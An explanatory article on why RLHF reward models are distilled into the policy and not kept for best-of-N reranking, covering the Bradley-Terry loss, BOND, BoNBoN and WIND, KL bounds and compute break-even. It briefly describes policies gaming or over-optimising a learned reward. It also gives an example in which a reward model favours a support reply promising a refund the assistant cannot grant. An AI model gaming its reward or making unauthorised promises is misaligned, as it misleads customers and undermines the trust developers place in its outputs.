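# Why learned reward models are distilled into the policy instead of kept as inference-time critics

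## Reward models and the two places they can be used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers train reward models on judgements from humans or another AI system, then use them to improve the language model that writes the answers. Liu, Cohen and colleagues observed in *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) that most researchers and engineers then deploy only the language model. They could also keep the reward model in the product to choose among several drafts of each answer.

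### The training pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and reward, whatever chooses the actions is called the policy. When reinforcement learning is applied to language models, the policy is the model that writes the answers.

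A language model trained only on web text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training that assistants get, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

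The classic recipe for that further training has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate demonstrations of good answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model follows instructions passably and becomes the reference policy, the fixed model from which later training starts.

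For the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To build the reward model, the team took a model from the first stage, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score that is higher for answers the contractors ranked higher. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

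The third stage needs no human labels. The policy answers a prompt from a set of 31,000, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeated many times, this would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, sensible or not, so the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who had run an earlier version of the pipeline on summaries of Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

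R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how much one distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

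The recipe worked well enough to become the template for later work. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3.

According to Lambert, newer pipelines devote much of their reinforcement learning to problems where a program can check the answer, and several laboratories now train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. Learned reward models now have a smaller role. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was trained with them in its final stage, alongside checkable problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, also puts its reward-model stage last, on the grounds that a learned reward is easy to game and the policy should be optimised against it as briefly as possible.

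### What the score means

Training the reward model comes down to one formula. For a prompt x with a preferred answer and a rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which supposes that each item has a hidden strength p and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r simplifies the fraction to σ(r_i − r_j). The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second, and minimising the loss maximises the probability the model gives to the labellers' actual choices. The loss is highest when the model is confidently wrong. With equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer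 leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

Suppose an internet provider runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that the company has charged her twice this month. One draft reply apologises and asks for the invoice number, and the reward model scores it 1.4. Another promises an immediate refund, which the assistant has no authority to grant, and scores 1.9. The gap of 0.5 means the model predicts that labellers would pick the second reply about 62% of the time. That prediction could be very accurate even if the customer never receives the refund.

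The 1.9 means very little on its own. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a 1.9 on a billing complaint is comparable with a 1.9 on a question about routers, though in practice the scores are probably comparable to some degree, since one network produces them all. The missing guarantee is harmless when ranking several drafts of the same reply, but it matters a good deal for a rule like "send anything below zero to a human".

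To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose judgements had gone into training. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. That is a respectable result, but the labellers' disagreement also shows how noisy the target is. Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that the target is the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

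### Optimising against it or consulting it

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey by Fernandes and colleagues, describes two ways to use a reward model. Developers can optimise the policy against it during training, as in the third stage above, so that the preferences it encodes end up in the policy's weights. Or they can use it during decoding, when the policy produces text for a user, by sampling a number of candidates, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. This second procedure is called best-of-N, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

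The two uses can be alternatives. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, notes that the reinforcement learning step is not strictly necessary after stage two, because ranking samples at inference can replace it. Developers can also do both by ranking candidates from a policy already trained against the same reward model. A third variant uses a reward model to reweight individual tokens as the policy writes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a single learned reward in both places. For reranking, that reward scored samples from a fixed policy, but during training the researchers kept refitting it on the policy's recent answers, because a scorer fitted only to the initial policy can end up rewarding cues that no longer separate the current answers from human ones.

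Some surveys divide the uses more finely. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) adds a stage after generation, where the reward guides revision of a finished answer, and calls training the most extensively explored use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds a stage before deployment, where the reward model helps to build a dataset for later fine-tuning. Both additions still fit the two-way division, which in practice depends on whether the reward model has to run while a customer waits. It does for revision but not for building a dataset.

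People who evaluate reward models now take both uses seriously. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark tested on more than 100 reward models, compares its scores with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO training. The scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but the paper claims only that they are a helpful signal for PPO. This at least suggests that a good reward model for one use need not be equally good for the other.

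### Four evaluators that are easy to confuse

People use "reward model" for almost anything that scores text. We can distinguish four kinds of evaluator by their input, their output and whether developers usually ship them.

| Evaluator | Reads | Returns | In the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | One score, meaningful next to other answers to the same prompt | Usually not |
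| Value model | A prompt and an unfinished answer | The reward the finished answer will probably get | Rarely; many teams never save it |
| Verifier | A problem and a proposed solution | An estimate of whether the solution is correct | Sometimes, to choose among samples |
| Safety classifier | A user's message, an answer, or both | A decision on whether the text breaks a content rule | Usually |

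The value model is a by-product of PPO. A reward model scores only complete answers, but PPO needs an estimate at each token of how well the finished answer is likely to score. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for this, which started with the reward model's weights and then diverged as it learned from the policy's unfinished answers. Liu and colleagues used a value model to help continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which leads to a gloomy sentence. A search that looked a few steps ahead chose "person" instead. It scored the fragments with the value model because there was no finished sentence yet for a reward model to score.

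An inference-time critic is any learned evaluator that scores outputs while the product is running in order to select, steer, block or flag them. The term can be misunderstood because reinforcement learning texts often use "the critic" more narrowly, to mean the value model.

Verifiers instead judge whether a solution is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) trained verifiers on sampled solutions to school mathematics problems, labeled only by their final answers, so bad reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. At test time, the generator produced many solutions and the verifier picked one. The terminology is inconsistent, and later work such as *V-STaR* (2024) calls these verifiers outcome-supervised reward models. They are also easy to confuse with value models, because many of them output a prediction at every token. Lambert distinguishes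 the two by the source of their training targets. These verifiers learn from fixed labels of right and wrong, while a value model learns from the current policy's own attempts, so its targets change as the policy does. Other verifiers judge each step of the reasoning separately, and some involve no learning, such as a program that runs tests on generated code.

A safety classifier differs from a reward model mainly in needing an absolute standard. It judges a single answer without comparing it to others, so its threshold must mean the same thing across prompts. The classifier can also be part of the generator. *Bridging the Gap* describes how LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, learned to predict the safety of its own candidate responses, and a filter removed those below a cut-off before the user saw any response.

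In the billing case, these evaluators could easily disagree. The reward model ranked the draft with the refund promise first. A verifier with access to the company's refund rules might mark that promise as false, and a safety classifier would probably pass both drafts, since neither contains anything harmful.

### One answer or sixteen

The internet provider now has a policy and a reward model, and can use them in two ways. In the first, its engineers train the policy against the reward model and then deploy the policy alone, so the customer with the double charge gets the first reply the policy writes. In the second, they deploy the reward model too. The policy drafts 16 replies to her message, the reward model scores each one, and she sees only the highest-scoring reply.

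Sixteen samples is a realistic number. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used 16, and picking the top-scored sample beat picking one of them at random in 26 of 27 configurations. The tasks were reasoning problems with right and wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of how much a support desk would gain.

Scoring a draft also takes much less compute than writing one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary reward model processes the complete answer in a single forward pass, whereas the policy has to generate it token by token. (Generative reward models lose much of this advantage because they write out a critique before giving a score.) The provider already has a scorer that predicts labellers' choices about as well as another labeller would,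 and running it adds little to the compute needed for each draft. Even so, developers normally leave the reward model out of the product once training is over.

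## What it means to distil a reward model into a policy

Distilling a reward model into a policy means changing the policy's weights until a single draft resembles the one the reward model would have selected. To make this exact, we have to specify the probability distribution over answers that training should produce. The literature has two main candidates, which are more closely related than they look: the distribution that follows from the penalised reward in the third training stage, and the distribution that best-of-N sampling produces.

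### The optimum of the training objective

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalised reward from the previous section becomes

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over answers y drawn from the policy π. Suppose for the moment that π can be any distribution at all, including ones that no neural network could represent. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

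J(π) = −β E_π[ log ( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The inner denominator would be a probability distribution over answers if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is simply

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

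This optimum is the reference policy with every answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the billing example, the draft with the refund promise scored 0.5 points higher, so the optimum multiplies the odds in its favour by e^1, or about 2.7, when β = 0.5, and by e^5, or about 148, when β = 0.1. The reward model's lack of a zero point doesn't matter here, because Z cancels any constant added to every score. An answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

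We have a formula for π*, but training is still useful because the formula is hard to use directly. It includes Z, a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. We can avoid computing Z by drawing drafts from the reference policy and accepting each with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score any answer can get. The accepted drafts follow π* exactly. But this takes e^(r_max/β)/Z drafts on average, which can be enormous when β is small, and we don't know r_max in advance.

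Sampling from π* token by token has a similar problem. The probability π* gives the next token is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the average of e^(r/β) over all continuations after that token, and the denominator is the same average before the token is added. A value model can estimate these averages, but it has to run during generation, while the user waits. Training the policy towards π* moves this work to training, though the resulting policy only approximates π*.

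### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Best-of-N also defines a distribution over answers, which we can write exactly. Assume no two answers have the same score. For an answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a sample from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let G(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F(y) − G(y) is the probability that the reference policy produces y.

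Best-of-N returns y when the highest score among the N drafts is exactly the score of y. All N independent drafts score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N. That figure includes the cases where every draft scores strictly lower, which have probability G(y)^N. Subtracting them leaves

π_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

This is the form that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use. At Google DeepMind, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived an equivalent product. A difference of N-th powers always contains the factor F − G, which here is π_ref(y), so

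π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × F(y)^(N−1) × [ 1 + G/F + (G/F)² + … + (G/F)^(N−1) ]

The middle factor shrinks the probability of bad answers exponentially in N. An answer in the bottom tenth of the reference policy's output has F of at most 0.1, so with N = 16 this factor multiplies its probability by at most 10^−15. The bracket corrects for drawing the same answer more than once and lies between 1 and N.

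Now compare the product with π*. Both have the form of the reference probability times a weight. If we set β = 1/(N−1) and use

r_BOND(y) = log F(y) + (1/(N−1)) log[ 1 + G/F + … + (G/F)^(N−1) ]

as the reward, then e^(r_BOND/β) reproduces the weight exactly. Best-of-N is therefore the solution of a KL-penalised problem, with N setting the strength of the penalty: more drafts mean a smaller β. Its reward is essentially the logarithm of the answer's quantile, its rank among the answers that the reference policy would give to the same prompt. For long answers the bracket hardly matters, since drawing the same one twice is very unlikely and the bracket is then close to N for nearly every answer.

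### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A to D, in rising order of score. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the worst answer is the most likely. With N = 4, best-of-N returns B when all four drafts are A or B and at least one is B, which has probability 0.7^4 − 0.4^4 = 0.214. For comparison, the last column of the table shows π* with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1.

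| Answer | Reference | F | G | Best-of-4 | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.416 | 0.314 |
| D (best) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.427 |

Best-of-4 gives the worst answer less probability than π* does, while π* gives more to the best answer. The difference comes from r_BOND, whose values for A to D are −0.92, −0.11, 0.24 and 0.41. Moving from A to B gains about 0.8, while moving from C to D gains only 0.17. Sessa and colleagues point out that a log-quantile reward mostly discourages bad answers, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero.

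Another difference is that π* depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-4 depends only on their order. If D scored 10 instead of 3, π* would put 99.9% of its probability on D, but the best-of-4 column would not change. A reward model that greatly overrates one answer therefore does less damage through best-of-N. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on order makes their reward harder to exploit than the raw score, although their experiments don't test this directly.

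### How far best-of-N moves from the reference

The KL divergence between the best-of-4 distribution and the reference in this example is about 0.59 nats. For years, papers computed that distance with the formula

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

which gives 0.64 for N = 4. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps growing forever.

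The error depends on how likely the individual answers are. If no answer has a reference probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With 16 drafts and no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the old formula is accurate enough for a long support reply. But when Beirami and colleagues gave a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already inaccurate at around 20 samples. The formula always errs by overstating the distance, so published curves that plot reward against it make best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

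A similar bound limits how often best-of-N beats the reference. If we draw N + 1 answers from the reference policy, give N to the best-of-N side and keep one as its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The best-of-N side therefore wins with probability N/(N+1), apart from ties. Beirami and colleagues showed that with ties counted as half a win, the win rate cannot exceed N/(N+1). For the four answers above, the win rate is 78%, just under the bound of 80%. With 16 answers, the bound is 94%, and the distance from the reference is at most 1.84 nats.

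The 94% win rate means that the reward model itself scores the selected answer higher in 94% of comparisons. People may agree with its rankings much less often.

By that measure, best-of-N is a very good target. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) derived the policy with the highest win rate against the reference at a given KL divergence. It has the same exponential form as π*, with the score's quantile in place of the raw score. Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of that optimum at N = 2 and gets closer as N rises. The proof assumes continuous scores, which is a mild simplification for long answers. A developer who cares about win rate and wants to change the model as little as possible therefore has little reason to look for a better distribution than best-of-N. The remaining problem is to sample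 from that distribution by generating one draft instead of N.

### Training towards the target

The oldest way to distil a reward model into a policy is the policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, uses the same loop of answering, scoring and updating as PPO. It subtracts a baseline, such as the average result of other answers in the batch, from each answer's penalised reward to reduce noise. The update then makes the answer more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the difference.

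The reward model contributes one number per answer, and none of its weights pass to the policy. The target can be π* or best-of-N, depending on which reward the algorithm uses. Since log π_BoN = log π_ref + (N−1) r_BOND, the divergence from the current policy to the best-of-N distribution expands to

KL(π ‖ π_BoN) = −(N−1) × { E_π[ r_BOND(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }, with β = 1/(N−1)

Reducing this divergence is the same as raising a penalised reward, so ordinary REINFORCE can do it. The algorithm needs the quantile F(y), whose exact value is unknown. To get a usable estimate, we can sample reference answers to the same prompt and compute the fraction that score no higher than y.

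Developers can also avoid reinforcement learning and fine-tune the policy to imitate best-of-N winners from the reference policy, as they would with human demonstrations. With unlimited data, this converges on the best-of-N distribution, but with the data Gui and colleagues had, it barely improved on the reference model. They call the method data-inefficient. One source of waste is that it discards N − 1 scored answers for every one it keeps.

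BoNBoN also uses the worst of the N answers. The best-of-N distribution determines how much the log-probability gap between the best and worst answers should widen relative to the reference model. The average increase is (N−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)), or about 18 nats for N = 8. The policy learns much faster from a loss that pushes each pair towards this figure than from plain imitation. But this loss constrains only the gap, so training can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the imitation loss, which keeps the best answers likely.

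Gui and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a dialogue task and a Reddit summarisation task. BoNBoN came closer to true best-of-N than either loss alone. DPO and IPO, two methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, could match its win rate only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of answers. The researchers used the same off-the-shelf reward model to choose the training pairs and judge the results. That is the right test of whether a policy has absorbed a given reward model, but it doesn't measure whether people would like the answers better.

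### BOND and the moving anchor

Imitating winners and following the policy gradient reduce two different divergences. Imitation reduces the forward one, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), which is large when the policy gives little probability to answers that best-of-N often returns. The policy learns to cover everything the target does, and may spread itself too widely. The policy gradient reduces the backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), which is large when the policy writes answers that best-of-N would rarely return. It can settle on a few safe answers and lose its variety. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two:

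(1 − w) KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

The training objective is a Jeffreys divergence. Each update combines an imitation step on a best-of-N winner with a REINFORCE step on the policy's own answer.

Sessa and colleagues first tried it on XSum, a summarisation task, with a T5 language model as the policy and a reward model trained to judge whether a summary follows from its source. They estimated quantiles from 16 reference samples per prompt, set N = 8 and compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1. The even mix (w = 0.5) lowered both divergences, whereas training on one alone left the other higher. It also raised the average log-quantile about as much as the pure backward version, and more than pure imitation. The pattern held at N = 4 and N = 16, and it fits the weak results Gui and colleagues got from plain imitation.

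With a large N, this takes a lot of compute because every winner requires N drafts, and raising the quantile estimates to the power N − 1 magnifies their errors. BOND avoids both problems by repeating best-of-N with a small N. Drawing the best of N from a distribution that is itself best-of-N gives best-of-N². In the four-answer example, best-of-2 changes the reference probabilities to 0.16, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.19, and a second round of best-of-2 gives exactly the best-of-4 column. Ten rounds would give best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two drafts at a time.

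During training, an "anchor" policy replaces the reference. The policy learns to match the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, training then updates the anchor toward the policy, and the cycle repeats. On XSum, runs with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, and those with smaller N did so sooner. The iterative version kept improving, with at least as much reward at a given KL divergence.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. The constant is calibrated so that an answer of median quality gets an average reward equal to its log-quantile. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5. The anchor's weights are a moving average of the policy's. On Google's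 open-weights Gemma 7B, this anchor reached the same reward as one updated every 50 steps, but at a clearly lower KL divergence.

Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE at four penalty strengths, from β = 0.001 to β = 1. J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four, and it didn't require choosing β beforehand. Google used this form of best-of-N distillation for released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. The gains are again measured by the reward model's own score. Continuing to raise that score can over-optimise the policy, so someone still has to decide when to stop training.

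When each round's policy becomes the next round's anchor, repetition keeps moving probability towards the highest-scoring answer. After six rounds of best-of-2 on the four answers, D has a probability of 99.9%. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case as a game between two policies, in which each wins by writing answers that outscore the other's. Repetition alone converges to an equilibrium of the game with no KL penalty. If every round also mixes in some of the original reference policy, the process converges to an equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, and the policy keeps some of its original spread.

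Their algorithm, WIND, solves a simpler version of the game, which has nearly the same solution when the penalty is small. It samples only two answers per prompt. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WIND scored 77.2% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, against 76.1% for Yang and colleagues' own variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, WIND scored 8.20 and the J-BOND variant 7.78. Their scores were almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gains are modest, but the MT-Bench grades at least come from a different judge than the one used in training.

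### Imitating good answers or learning from scores

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to be wary of fine-tuning on selected samples, despite its simplicity. The paper compares two ways to train a model on reasoning problems. The first trains the model to imitate n correct solutions, including their intermediate working. The second takes n of the model's own attempts, each with a reward, trains a verifier on them and optimises the policy against that verifier. The reward is higher when the model reaches the right answer in fewer tokens.

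A capable base model solves the same problem in many ways, some direct and some full of detours. A policy trained by imitation learns to copy this whole mixture, with no signal that the direct solutions are better, whereas a policy trained on scores can shift towards them. With n training examples and a budget of H tokens per solution, the imitation policy's shortfall against the best nearby policy can be as large as H/√n, while the score-trained policy's is at most on the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap grows like √H.

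The result holds only if the base model's solutions vary a lot in reward and the model has a reasonable chance of producing one clearly better than its own average. Without such solutions, a verifier has nothing useful to identify.

Setlur and colleagues compared actual reinforcement learning with imitation only on a toy task, where GPT2-xl had to include a hidden five-token sequence in its output. Reinforcement learning against a learned verifier stayed near the best achievable policy up to fairly large token budgets, while imitation fell further behind as the budget grew. When they made the base model's solutions more uniform, imitation did better than reinforcement learning, mainly because the verifier had become less accurate.

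Their larger experiments used Llama models on the MATH benchmark. The verifier-based method there was best-of-N, with the verifier still running at test time, and it needed about an eighth of the imitator's compute. This result supports keeping an evaluator in the product, but it is weak evidence about which training method distils one best. The theory also concerns answers that vary in length and efficiency, so I would not rely on it for short support replies. Still, the theory is consistent with the BoNBoN and BOND experiments, where plain imitation of winners also did worst.

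### What the policy has at the end

All these methods change how likely the policy is to write each answer, but none gives it a function that scores any given answer, as the reward model does. Even after perfect distillation, ranking answers by the policy's probabilities can give a different order from ranking them by reward. In the four-answer example, a policy that perfectly matched best-of-4 would return C with probability 0.416 and D with probability 0.344, although D has the higher score. D is less likely because the reference policy seldom wrote it.

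Dividing each answer's trained probability by its reference probability restores the correct order here, since D has become 3.4 times as likely as before and C only 2.1 times. But that calculation also requires the reference policy, and it assumes that training reached its target exactly. Only experiments can show whether a real trained policy can still rank answers.

Suppose a human agent at the internet provider writes her own reply about the double charge, and the company wants to compare it with the assistant's draft. The reward model can quickly score both replies. The deployed policy can only provide the probability that it would have written her exact words, which is close to zero for all but very short replies, whether they are good or bad.

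## The compute argument: paying once in training or on every query

The usual argument against reranking is that it takes too much compute. Best-of-N needs N drafts and N scores for every query. Training the policy against the same reward model also takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it once, and every later query needs only one draft. Training therefore uses less compute overall if the product answers enough queries and if one draft from the trained policy is about as good as the best of N from the original policy. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, regard best-of-N as equal in quality to the leading training methods, but too compute-intensive to run without modification.

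The costs fit into a short formula. The claim about quality needs experiments, and their results conflict.

### The break-even volume

Let g be the cost of generating one answer, s the cost of scoring one, and C the cost of training the policy against the reward model. A query costs N(g + s) with reranking and g with the trained policy, so reranking adds (N − 1)g + Ns to every query. Training has paid for itself after

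Q = C / ( (N − 1)g + N s )

queries. The cost of building the reward model drops out because both options need one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the internet provider samples 16 drafts per message, scoring a draft takes a tenth as much compute as writing it, and training the policy takes as much as generating 10 million answers. If writing one draft takes g, reranking adds 15g for the extra drafts and 1.6g for scoring, or 16.6g per message. Training then breaks even after 10 million divided by 16.6, or about 600,000 messages. A support desk with 2,000 messages a day would need ten months to reach that volume, while a public chatbot with a million a day would need less than a day. With 4 drafts per message, reranking adds only 3.4g, and the support desk would need about four years to break even.

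The assumption about scoring needs checking because the actual ratio depends on the sizes of the two models. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) timed best-of-N on mathematics problems with three generators and reward models of roughly 8 billion parameters. The last column below puts their ratios into the formula, again with N = 16 and with training compute equal to that of generating 10 million answers with the same generator.

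| Generator | Scoring time as a share of generation time | Extra cost per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 101% | 31.1g | 320,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 26.4g | 380,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 16.8g | 600,000 |

These shares are calculated from the total times that Yuan and colleagues report. The team also lists lower shares for scoring (33.5%, 29.4% and 9.1%), but those don't match its own totals. The results for the two smaller generators probably overstate how long scoring has to take, because the team generated answers with software built for fast serving but scored them with a general-purpose library.

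Generation takes most of the compute when the generator is much larger than the scorer. When the two are about the same size, scoring can take as much compute as generation. Even then, the break-even volume only halves, so an error in s matters less than an error in C, which can easily be off by a factor of ten.

The formula also assumes that the sixteenth draft costs as much as the first. Sun and colleagues point out that a GPU writing only a few answers at a time spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory and leaves part of its computing capacity idle. In their tests, a single GPU with 80 GB of memory could write 120 drafts at once. Extra drafts may therefore cost much less for a provider with a quiet support desk and its own hardware. On a busy service, most of that saving disappears because other customers' messages would have used the same capacity.

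### The cost of training

Estimates of C for real systems are rare, but *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives one for image generators. It compares best-of-16 sampling from a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, and calculates the same break-even volume. Generating one image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, and checking it added 0.04 seconds. Best-of-16 therefore used 16.4 times as much GPU time as generating a single image, so every 1,000 GPU-hours of training were recovered after about 134,000 prompts.

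According to the owner of the training code, training the model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which gives a break-even volume of 267,000 prompts. The same compute would generate roughly 4 million images, so the 10 million answers in the illustration are at least not absurd. But a newer method reportedly reached a similar benchmark score in about 90 hours on faster GPUs. Bhatnagar counts each of those as three of the older hours and gets a break-even volume of only 36,000 prompts. At least for this task, distilling now saves compute at a much lower volume of prompts.

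The provider must spend C again each time it moves to a new base model. If it does so every six months, it needs about 3,300 messages a day, using the illustrative numbers, to break even before the next change. C should also include failed training runs. Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, whereas best-of-N has little to tune beyond N, which the provider can change at any time.

None of this matters much for a large consumer product. If the provider handled a million messages a day, then after about two months the policy would have saved as much compute as its training used, even if C were a hundred times higher than in the illustration.

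### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

The formula treats the two options as equally good. OpenAI compared them in 2021 using human judges. The models are now outdated, but few later comparisons use the same learned reward model in training and at inference and also have people judge the results.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web and citing what it found. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty, as in the standard pipeline, and also for best-of-N on the imitation-trained model, with no further training.

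With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and a single answer from the reinforcement-learning policy to the same baseline 58% of the time. In log odds, these gains are 0.75 and 0.32, so reinforcement learning produced less than half the gain of reranking. If the Bradley-Terry model holds here, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement-learning policy about 61% of the time.

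Nakano and colleagues suggest several explanations. Having many attempts may help in itself. With browsing, 64 attempts also visit many more websites, and the reward model can judge what they found with hindsight. The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation-trained and reranked policies, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement learning. The team also may not have found the best training settings. I think the browsing explanation matters for how far the result carries over. Writing a support reply from a fixed set of company rules involves much less luck than searching the web, so extra attempts would probably help less.

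Combining the two methods hardly helped. Reinforcement learning slightly improved single answers, but when the team reranked 64 answers, sampling them from the policy trained with reinforcement learning was little better than sampling them from the policy without it. Both steps optimised the same reward model, so the second had less to gain and more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Reinforcement learning had also made the policy's answers more alike, which left reranking with less variety to choose from. The team dropped reinforcement learning from its final systems for simplicity.

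For a fixed amount of compute per question, a developer can use a larger model or generate more drafts from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues measured this trade-off with a separate reward model, and WebGPT used the three combinations they found efficient: 4 drafts at 760 million parameters, 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion. Some reranking was nearly always worth the compute, but too much was wasteful.

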